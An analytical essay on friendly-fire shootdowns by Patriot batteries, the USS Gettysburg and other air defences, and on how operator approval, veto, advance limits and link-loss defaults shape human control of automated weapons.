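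The board named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board remained puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The third was Patriot's way of operating, in which the protocol was largely automatic and operators learned to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missile engagements among about 41,000 friendly flights. With harmless aircraft so heavily outnumbering missiles, the base-rate problem becomes severe.

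Patriot crews had also lost some of their skill at following aircraft because twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The description "largely automatic" and the Ministry of Defence's account of a crew that decided within a minute can both be true. A person launched the missile at the Tornado, but the computer had made the identification, and the crew had little means of challenging it. Many descriptions of such a battery would say that a human was in the loop. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. Those changes matter just as much as operator control, because an extra approval from someone who saw the same wrong icon would have added little.

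In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot believed to be an enemy missile site. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot had also targeted a third coalition aircraft, probably the one that fired. A wrongly identified aircraft can shoot back, so a mistake by either side can endanger both.

### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

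Twenty-one years later, the US Navy made a similar mistake when a person was clearly in charge of the decision. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there.

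The two crew of one jet watched the first missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected before it destroyed the jet. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet, whose pilot had switched on the afterburners to outrun it. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

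The problems that led the cruiser Gettysburg to fire on two friendly jets began hours earlier. The air defence plan for that night's operations had not been fully approved, and some of the units involved had not received it. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded to American strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors. By the end of the night, observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets carried the tag "unknown".

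That tag should have prompted the crew to find out more. But the crew wrongly believed that all its own aircraft were on deck, so it read all the other evidence differently, and anything still flying towards the ship looked like an attack.

The equipment that might have corrected the belief was unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of the cruiser's IFF, including old data left on the display and replies that the system did not match to the right track. The sailors on duty didn't know it was failing. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar too.

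In the Tornado case, the aircraft couldn't respond to identification queries, and its crew didn't know. On the Gettysburg, the fault was on the interrogating side. Either fault leaves a friendly aircraft unidentified as friendly and may not set off an alarm.

Investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to shoot, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved him of command about a month later. So the system prompted for human approval and received it, but the captain who gave it had lost track of the friendly aircraft.

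Nobody stopped the shooting quickly either. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a codeword for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders recognised what was happening too late to use it. The group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that people either didn't hear calls to cease fire or ignored them. The second missile followed the first within about a minute, so even a prompt order would have had to reach the crew quickly to prevent it.

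The cruiser and the carrier also had little practice together. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names this lack of shared training as a cause, along with poor cohesion and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough.

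That official summary doesn't mention the identification equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the service had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system. Central Command's account of the Tornado shootdown had emphasised a broken transponder on the British aircraft, while the Navy's 2025 summary emphasised human error. Someone who read only the short summaries would classify the first incident as a technical failure and the second as human error, but the fuller accounts describe both kinds of failure in each case.

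### When people make the identification

Automation plays little or no part in some wrongful engagements. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that had been tracked correctly, because they thought it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. They were in the middle of a fight with Iranian boats, the airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used, and a mix-up over track numbers seems to have led them to confuse it with another aircraft. The naval analyst quoted by American Homefront Project (2025) compared this case with the Gettysburg's and warned that what appears on a screen can be deceptive, but a more accurate sensor would not have corrected the Vincennes crew's confusion.

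On 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack on Kuwait, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026) reported US Central Command's statement that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the jets by mistake. The case is easy to misclassify because many readers will have taken that phrase to mean a missile battery like Patriot.

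Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relayed a different account from the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said that a Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had mistaken the three jets for enemies and fired one missile at each. Kuwait's forces were on maximum alert and treated the F-15Es as hostile when they appeared on radar. If this account is right, the accident was a pilot's error, and we can learn almost nothing about autonomous air defence from it. However, the account rests on unnamed sources, and Central Command declined to add to its statement.

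The Kuwaitis may have been under pressure because of an attack the day before. An Iranian Shahed drone had got past the defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026), which reports a US Army investigation. A missed attack makes holding fire seem riskier, to a pilot as much as to a commander who sets a software threshold. It is not known whether the Port Shuaiba attack influenced this pilot.

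These cases suggest that taking the decision away from software might not end such accidents, because people also mistake friends for enemies, especially when they expect an attack. But the cases don't show that automation is harmless. In the Patriot cases, software applied one set of overly broad criteria, and every battery with the same settings could have made the same mistake on the same night.

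### Sorting the causes

The inquiries describe combinations of causes, so most cases belong in several rows of the table.

| Cause | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | Tornado, Navy F/A-18, Gettysburg, Vincennes, F-15Es | Software or people took an aircraft for a missile or an enemy fighter |
| Wrong mode or early permission | A-6; arguably both Patriot cases | An officer ordered fire too soon; Patriot ran a largely automatic protocol amid heavy friendly traffic |
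| Wrong zone or position data | A-6, Tornado, Gettysburg | Nobody confirmed the tow plane's position; return routes ignored Patriot's arcs; a crew thought all its jets had landed |
| Equipment fault | Tornado, Gettysburg | IFF failed without warning; the data link was unreliable |
| Lost coordination | Tornado, Gettysburg | A battery lacked its communications equipment; two ships had barely trained together |
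| No time to abort | Tornado, Gettysburg | The battery's crew had about a minute; the cruiser launched again within about a minute |

The equipment faults that the inquiries found were in the parts that tell friends from enemies. None of the inquiries found that a gun or launcher fired because it had broken, so every one of these systems would have passed a test that only checked whether the weapon fired on command and hit what it aimed at.

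Lack of time to abort is a somewhat doubtful explanation. The Tornado's crew needed the battery to wait perhaps a few seconds longer, and the A-6's crew needed less than half a minute. Those periods are short, but much longer than the fraction of a second in which some armoured vehicles' defences react. The Patriot crew would have had time to act on better information.

A second table lists the limit that failed in each case and one that would probably have prevented the accident. The last column is partly a matter of judgement, since no inquiry can repeat the events with different settings.

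| Case | Limit in force that failed | Limit that would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A-6, 1996 | Supervision: an officer had to confirm the plane's position | Time: no permission to fire until the plane was clear |
| Tornado, 2003 | Target type: missiles only, but the computer called the jet a missile | A narrower target profile, based on Iraq's known weapons |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Target type, for the same reason | Place: a protected corridor for returning aircraft |
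| Gettysburg, 2024 | Supervision: the captain approved the shots | Place: no firing into the carrier's landing approach without the carrier's confirmation |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Supervision: the crew made the identification | An independent check against civilian flights |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Supervision: the pilot's own identification, on the Journal's account | Too early to say |

The Tornado and both of the Gettysburg's targets were on their way home. Like an attacking missile, a returning aircraft flies towards what the defences protect, often while descending. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors in its 2005 report, and one might have protected the Super Hornets nearly twenty years later.

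An enemy who discovered a corridor could send missiles down it, and a fleet under attack from cruise missiles can't leave a gap in its defences. Crews could therefore still be allowed to fire at targets in the corridor, but in addition to the usual evidence they would need confirmation from the carrier's crew, who know whether they are still expecting aircraft. Under this rule, the Gettysburg's crew would have had to check with the carrier before firing. Commanders could also move the corridor between missions.

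The limit on target type failed in a more troubling way, because it looked so strict. A rule against shooting at aircraft depends on the system's ability to recognise them, but a rule against firing into a particular part of the sky does not. Limits on place and time are therefore better backups for a weak classifier than another rule about target type, as long as the weapon's position and heading data are correct.

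### The missing denominator

Nobody outside the armed forces can calculate how often these weapons fire at the wrong target, because that requires both the number of failures and the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. Data from the 2003 invasion of Iraq come closest to providing both, but even there the rate depends almost entirely on what one counts.

| What the two aircraft shot down are divided by | Number | Result |
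|---|---|---|
| Coalition flights | About 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Known Patriot targets: nine ballistic missiles and two aircraft | 11 | 18% |
| Patriot sightings of friendly aircraft, if there were only a million | 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

All three results describe the same two accidents. A manufacturer could quote the last and a critic the second, and both would have the arithmetic right. The Defense Science Board says only that possible sightings of friendly aircraft were "in the millions", so the true figure in the bottom row would be even smaller. The board used that number to explain how even a very unlikely error could kill people when about 60 batteries had so many chances to make it.

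The risk per flight near a battery matters most to a pilot, but many of the 41,000 flights may never have come within a Patriot's range. Someone deciding how far to trust a Patriot launch would want to know the share of launches aimed at the wrong thing. The 18% is only a rough guide to that share, because the list of targets may be incomplete. One briefing the board received was titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", which implies at least 15 volleys against 11 known targets. Some volleys may have been second attempts at the same target. Others might have been fired at nothing, and a public count of enemy missiles destroyed would not reveal them.

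Arms Control Today reported in 2003 that Central Command had not announced how many Patriot missiles it had fired. Central Command did say that Patriot had not engaged six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Any fair account of the system's performance should include such decisions not to fire, but armed forces rarely publish them. They even more rarely publish cases in which a computer labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew correctly ignored it. Those cases would be the best evidence of how often the software is wrong and how often people catch its errors.

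Even if the records were perfect, two accidents in 41,000 flights would be too few to estimate the accident rate precisely. A standard 95% interval for rare, independent events runs from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 170,000. The real uncertainty is larger because the accidents were probably not independent, since both involved the same kind of system under the same doctrine.

The public also learns about some accidents more readily than others. The Gettysburg's targeting of a third Super Hornet became public through the Navy's investigation into the loss of the first. If both missiles had missed, people outside the Navy would probably never have read a 152-page report on that night. The Navy still took almost a year to release the findings and redacted many of the conclusions. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified.

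The published cases are also biased toward victims whose deaths are likely to be investigated. A military aircraft has a known crew, a flight plan and often a data recorder, and its owners want to know why it didn't come back. A fisherman whose boat fits the profile of an attack craft has none of these, and the force that killed him may never learn that it made a mistake. The cases are therefore reasonable evidence of how such systems fail, but poor evidence of how often they fail or whom they usually harm.

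## Supervision by an operator who is present

In most published shootdown cases, an operator at a console had the power to prevent the shot. How useful that power is depends first on how many seconds the operator has to use it.

### The time budget

Suppose a base's radar detects a missile 10 km away, and the defenders have to destroy it at least 1.5 km from the base because wreckage from a closer hit could reach them. The missile covers the 8.5 km in between in about 28 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 9 seconds at 900 m/s.

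The operator gets only part of that. The time left for a human decision is

T = (D − d) ÷ v − s

D is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, d is the distance by which the defenders must have stopped it, v is its speed, and s is the time the system needs for its own work. If the computer takes 3 seconds to form a track and classify it, and the interceptor takes another 3 to launch and reach the missile, s is 6 seconds. The operator then has 22 seconds to deal with the slower missile but only 3.4 seconds, less than a sixth as long, to deal with the faster one, which travels at three times the speed.

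Because the 6 seconds are fixed, doubling the detection range also more than doubles the operator's time. If the radar detects the fast missile at 20 km instead of 10, the operator has 14.6 seconds, more than four times as long. Slower targets also leave more time. A propeller-driven drone at 50 m/s takes 170 seconds to cover the same 8.5 km, so an operator could call the nearest airfield to ask whose it is.

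Several missiles at once have to share the operator's attention:

| Missiles arriving together | Seconds for each at 300 m/s | Seconds for each at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the operator loses no time moving between tracks or deciding which to look at first. The spacing of the missiles matters as much as their number. Eight slow missiles arriving a minute apart leave the operator the full 22 seconds for each, so an attacker who wants to overwhelm the operator will send them together.

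### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

The Patriot missile system can run with either operator approval or an operator veto. In semi-automatic mode, it will not fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

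When the operator runs out of time, a battery that needs approval holds fire on the unchecked tracks, while one subject to a veto fires at them. Suppose eight tracks approach together at 300 m/s, seven of them missiles and one a friendly jet coming home, and the operator needs six seconds to check each track. Under either rule, the operator works with the same speed and care and can check three tracks in 22 seconds. With approval, the battery fires at three tracks at most, so at least four missiles arrive unopposed. With a veto, it fires at everything the operator has not stopped, so the jet survives only if it is among the three tracks checked, a 38% chance.

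An operator also can't veto a shot beforehand if the computer fires as soon as it is ready, however far away the missile is. Designers can add a delay, but the weapon might need those seconds to fire again if the first shot misses. Patriot's operators have a little longer because they can also abort an interceptor in flight, which isn't possible with a gun's shells.

The remaining option is to set limits in advance. A commander might bar the weapon from firing into the arc that returning aircraft use, or at anything slower than a certain speed. The jet in the example would then be safe even if eighty tracks arrived at once, because its safety would no longer depend on how quickly an operator reacted.

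| Arrangement | When a person judges | If the operator does nothing | With too many tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each shot | After detection | The weapon holds fire | Missiles get through |
| Veto shots | After detection | The weapon fires | It fires at tracks nobody has checked |
| Limits set in advance | Hours or days earlier | The weapon fires inside the limits | The limits hold, mistakes included |

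When limits are set in advance, people make judgements earlier and with different information. The day before an attack, a commander has time to study maps and flight schedules, consult a lawyer and argue with colleagues, but cannot know that a friendly jet will return early with a failed transponder. An advance judgement also applies to every track that meets its criteria, so one bad setting can cause the same mistake many times.

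The person who makes the judgement may change too. Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile reflected the judgement of people who weren't in Kuwait when the Tornado came in to land.

Supervisors can set useful limits only if the system is built to accept them. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence how the computer chose its engagements. An engineer at the manufacturer told him its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless things fly there, and in a nuclear war the defenders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and friendly jets. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic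 mode.

That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles that came in too fast for step-by-step human control. The Army left the war pleased with the automatic mode and, in Hawley's view, complacent about it.

The American military as a whole now expects to move in the same direction. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output, a problem the Army already knew from Patriot.

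### How Patriot crews came to trust the computer

After the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the study that followed. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the inquiries, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate the system.

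The team found that the problem had begun long before the war. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Crews practised fixed drills until they were good at them, and commanders took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions. One official inquiry concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

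Boredom made this worse. Hawley argues that people cannot watch a machine closely for long when nothing unusual happens, and that they are slow to notice when something goes wrong and to take over. They also get less practice at taking over when the machine usually works well. An operator who has watched a computer label a thousand tracks correctly has good reason to believe the next label, so the rare error is hard to catch.

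This case study of two accidents has no comparison group or effect size, so it can't show how often a better-trained crew would have stopped the shots. Hawley was not a neutral investigator either, because he had warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode since the early 1990s. But he put the warning in an unpublished 1992 paper, so hindsight is a less likely explanation for his conclusions. He says that a senior specialist on the Army's own investigating team read the paper after the war and told him he had predicted everything that happened.

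The Army responded by adding more oversight of firing decisions, including similar incidents in its training, and teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. By 2017, however, Hawley reported that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in operational tests, especially when the tests departed from the script.

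### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake, which the Vincennes crew made, is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a trustworthy machine. Experiments can measure both, but the Patriot study could not.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft each as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer and participants could change theirs. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

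Participants who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people trust it more, so very short training courses could be counterproductive.

But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in untimed practice rounds, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice only 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. Trained operators would presumably be closer to 18%.

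*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were at most 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. Across all of those rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice only, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

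This is encouraging, and the researchers suggest that military education may explain it, though they say they cannot prove that. The cadets had scored 77% in practice against 52% for the public, but the difference remained after the model adjusted for this. A harder problem is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI tools and seen them make mistakes. The cadets were also students who volunteered for a twelve-minute survey, so the result may not hold for soldiers at the end of a night shift.

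The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The 702 members of the public each played five easy rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds in all, which is close to the paper's total of 1,592. So the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and participants who kept a correct first answer in those rounds did not reject the advice.

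*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, which, unknown to them, was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

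They still used some judgment. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether those answers were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. They were more willing to change wrong answers, and those who kept their answers had been more confident to begin with. Still, participants would have done much better if they had ignored the robot.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between this result and the cadets'. The cadets could look at the aircraft again and check the shape of its wings and tail, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and nobody told them afterwards whether the robot had been right. The researchers say they did not mean to model real targeting, but their experiment resembles the situation of an operator who sees an icon on a screen and has no way to check it.

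The rest of the recent evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser wrote that they had followed it blindly, though people seldom describe their own decisions that way.

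In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants relied more on AI when they had to hurry, including when it was wrong. Automation bias was not the main bias in the experiment, and AI help seemed to reduce the overall loss of performance under time pressure. A hurried operator may therefore be right to rely on a good machine most of the time, but poorly placed to catch its failures.

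Having a stake in the outcome is not enough to keep operators from trusting a computer too much. Patriot crews did so even though they had some expertise and their own lives were at risk. The experiments may understate the danger at a console, where a Patriot operator sees the computer's label before making a judgment. Horowitz and Kahn's participants, the cadets and Holbrook's participants all gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, so they had an opinion to defend.

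People in the experiments also had to act to follow the machine, whereas an operator with a veto follows it by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A missed veto is much closer to that kind of error.

### When a veto counts as control

The ICRC, in its statement to the UN talks, *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, urged governments to explain what "meaningful" or "effective" human control means in practice. Other phrases, such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", leave the same question open. American air defence units have operated for decades under a requirement for "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody has clearly defined this requirement, and officials have treated it as met with little more than a "warm body"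 at the console.

A better test would be whether the operator could realistically prevent a wrongful shot. To do that, the operator needs time, information, understanding, authority and a working stop command. If any one of these is missing, the operator's veto can fail.

The operator needs enough time to check a track after the system has processed it, even when the screen shows as many other tracks as an enemy is likely to send. A crew may have plenty of time to check a single drone and almost none to check eight fast missiles, so it makes little sense to call a weapon human-supervised without specifying the kind of attack.

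Information means evidence independent of the computer's conclusion, such as a flight schedule, a second radar or a voice on the radio. An operator who sees only an icon has no grounds for agreeing or disagreeing with it. An operator at the site has an advantage. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* notes that remote operators have less context and so depend more on the machine.

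Operators also have to understand what the machine is doing and when it tends to be wrong. The Patriot crews knew their drills, but they did not know how easily the computer could misidentify a jet as a missile.

Formal authority to stop the weapon is effective only if a junior operator can use it without asking anyone and will not suffer for a reasonable decision that turns out badly. After the shootdown of the Navy F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge for failing to abort the engagement after launch. The officer had the authority to stop the missile, but the unit's training discouraged using it. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged.

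The stop command has to reach the weapon and take effect before the harm is irreversible. During the Gettysburg shootdown, radio calls to cease fire went unheeded. A single switch at the console is better than a spoken order relayed through several people, and the operator should be able to see immediately that the switch has worked.

### Suspending the weapon between attacks

Few real engagements with fast missiles would pass that test, which is why critics call such supervision nominal. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises this objection about pilots who will supervise armed drones. If the software rapidly lists targets during a fight, the pilot may not notice that it has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as an enemy. The paper adds that some weapons already work so fast that their controllers feel overwhelmed. Hawley comes close to agreeing, since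 he considers it in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. A supervisor in that position may have little influence over what the system does and still be blamed for its mistakes.

The best reply is that the supervisor has time to act between attacks, since a deployment lasts months and each attack only minutes. The supervisor can switch the weapon off, narrow its target profile, bar it from firing into an arc of the sky or find out which aircraft are due to return. None of this requires fast reactions, and it suits people much better than trying to outpace a missile.

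After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, Patriot commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. The system could still track and classify objects, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave the commanders a chance to check the target again.

The Navy F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement. In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge, intending only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the jet. Hawley's 2007 report had said that the system misclassified the jet itself, so the technical details are less certain than the confusion over the order.

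The suspension worked while it was in place, because a launcher on standby could not fire. Then an officer hurriedly lifted it with an order meant only to ready the launcher. The order also caused the computer to fire, which the officer either didn't know would happen or had forgotten. In a safer system, returning a launcher to ready would also put the battery back into approval mode, and a crew would have to choose automatic fire deliberately.

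Some attacks would still justify automatic fire. Hawley does not oppose it against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking everything. If warning comes several minutes ahead, a commander can decide with some care to switch to automatic mode, and switch back when the salvo is over. With less warning, suspending the weapon leaves the base undefended, as it would under mortar fire.

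After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, imposed a much stricter suspension that barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

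## What the system does when no operator is available

In 2003, after the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, a battery that got no answer had to hold fire. Holding fire was its default state, which is what a system does when it leaves its operating envelope or receives no human input. Every weapon has a default state, even if nobody chose it, and a landmine's is to stay armed.

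An operator can be unavailable in four ways. The operator may be remote, with a working link to the weapon but no way of reaching it in person. The link may fail. The operator may be overloaded, with more to check than time allows. Or the weapon may never have had an operator, as with a minefield.

Designers can choose from four main defaults. The weapon can hold fire while its sensors and alarms keep running, finish only the engagements a person has already approved, keep defending within tighter limits, such as a narrower arc of sky, or shut down altogether.

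| Operator | Hold fire | Finish approved engagements | Defend within tighter limits | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Works if the threat is slow enough for the operator to approve each shot | Works while the operator can still abort | Useful when the threat is too fast for the link | Somebody may have to travel to the site to restart it |
| Link lost | Protects bystanders, but an enemy can silence the weapon by jamming | Reasonable for an incoming missile, risky for a vehicle | Protects the base if the profile is narrow | The base loses its radar warning too |
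| Overloaded | Unchecked missiles get through | Keeps the benefit of checks already made | Leaves fewer tracks to check | Wastes an operator who could still help |
| Nobody assigned | Leaves a loaded weapon behind | There are no approvals to finish | Acceptable only with a fixed end time | The safest ending, if it needs no outside signal |

During a mortar attack on a base, soldiers still get the alarm if the gun holds fire while its radar keeps running, but a complete shutdown leaves them with neither gun nor alarm.

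### Remote operators

A remote operator can approve or veto a shot much as someone at the site can, but more slowly. If the link adds a second in each direction, an operator who had 3.4 seconds to judge a fast missile would have only 1.4. A remote operator also can't walk over and cut the power if the software freezes.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review most of them but exempts some supervised weapons that defend against missiles and other objects. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that it required people to be located with an exempt weapon, which let them shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that defend a base from somewhere else and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

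The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon fails. It lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. A remote gun that keeps firing after its link fails does not seem to fit this definition, because nobody can end the engagement. To fit, the gun would have to stop by itself, or somebody nearby would need a switch to stop it.

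Scharre also points out that the new exemption covers a weapon that defends people only if it is for local defence against attacks that are urgent or too large to handle otherwise, but sets no such condition for a weapon that defends an uncrewed vessel. It would make more sense to set the condition for uncrewed vessels instead, because the owner may lose a boat if its gun doesn't fire, but people may die if a gun at a base doesn't.

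### When the link fails

A weapon's computer can detect a lost link only by the absence of messages it expected, so designers have to decide how long it should wait before treating the link as lost. Suppose the operator's console sends a message every second, and 1% of the messages go missing at random. If the weapon treats two missing messages in a row as a lost link, it will raise a false alarm about every three hours. If it waits for three, false alarms will come about every twelve days. Real radio interference tends to come in bursts, which makes false alarms more frequent and gives designers a reason to set a longer wait. But a longer wait also means that when the link is really lost, the weapon operates for longer with nobody able to veto a shot.

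Silence from the operator is especially dangerous for a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes the shot, because the computer can't distinguish a dead link from an operator who agrees. A weapon that needs approval won't fire if the link is dead, since no approval arrives. Engineers can protect a veto system in the same way by having the console transmit a continuous permission to fire, which lapses when the signal stops.

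Enemies can also jam the link at a time of their choosing. If the weapon's default is to hold fire, jamming stops it from firing. If the default is unrestricted automatic fire, jamming removes the operator's veto, and the enemy can then send decoys or wait for the weapon to fire on returning friendly aircraft. Enemies can exploit any default, so designers have to ask what an enemy would gain by triggering it.

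Finishing approved engagements seems a good compromise because a person has judged each target, but it depends on how quickly that judgement goes out of date. If an operator approved a shot at an incoming missile five seconds before the link failed, the judgement still holds. Ten minutes after approval of a shot at a tank, the crew may have climbed out to surrender, and no one can call off the attack. A weapon with this default therefore needs an expiry time on each approval, measured in seconds for missiles and not much longer for vehicles with people nearby.

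A loitering munition can hold fire when no operator is available, but it still has to come down when its fuel runs out. Its designers need to plan where it will land or crash, and its navigation has to work without the operator's link.

### The cost of a silent gun

Suppose a base-defence gun loses its operator link for an hour, with a 5% chance of a mortar attack in that time. An attack would kill two people on average if the gun held fire, and firing would prevent 80% of those deaths. Holding fire would therefore lead to roughly 0.08 more deaths from mortar attacks on average, which makes it worse than continuing if the gun would kill fewer people than that by mistake.

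The gun's profile covers only mortar shells, and the chance that it wrongly shoots down a helicopter with four people aboard during that hour is 1 in 10,000. Continuing to fire therefore leads to 0.0004 deaths on average, and holding fire leads to 200 times as many.

Suppose the profile also includes slow drones, and the chance of hitting the helicopter rises to 3%. Continuing to fire would then lose 0.12 lives on average, which is justified only if shooting down drones saves at least 0.04 lives in addition to the 0.08 saved from mortar fire. The commander would probably do better to remove drones from the profile until the link returns and keep defending against shells. Saving more lives than are lost on average does not make every shot lawful, but it is a good reason to plan for a mode between normal operation and holding fire entirely.

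The crew of the RAF Tornado might have survived if a rule had required the Patriot battery to narrow its criteria for recognising a missile while it was cut off from other units.

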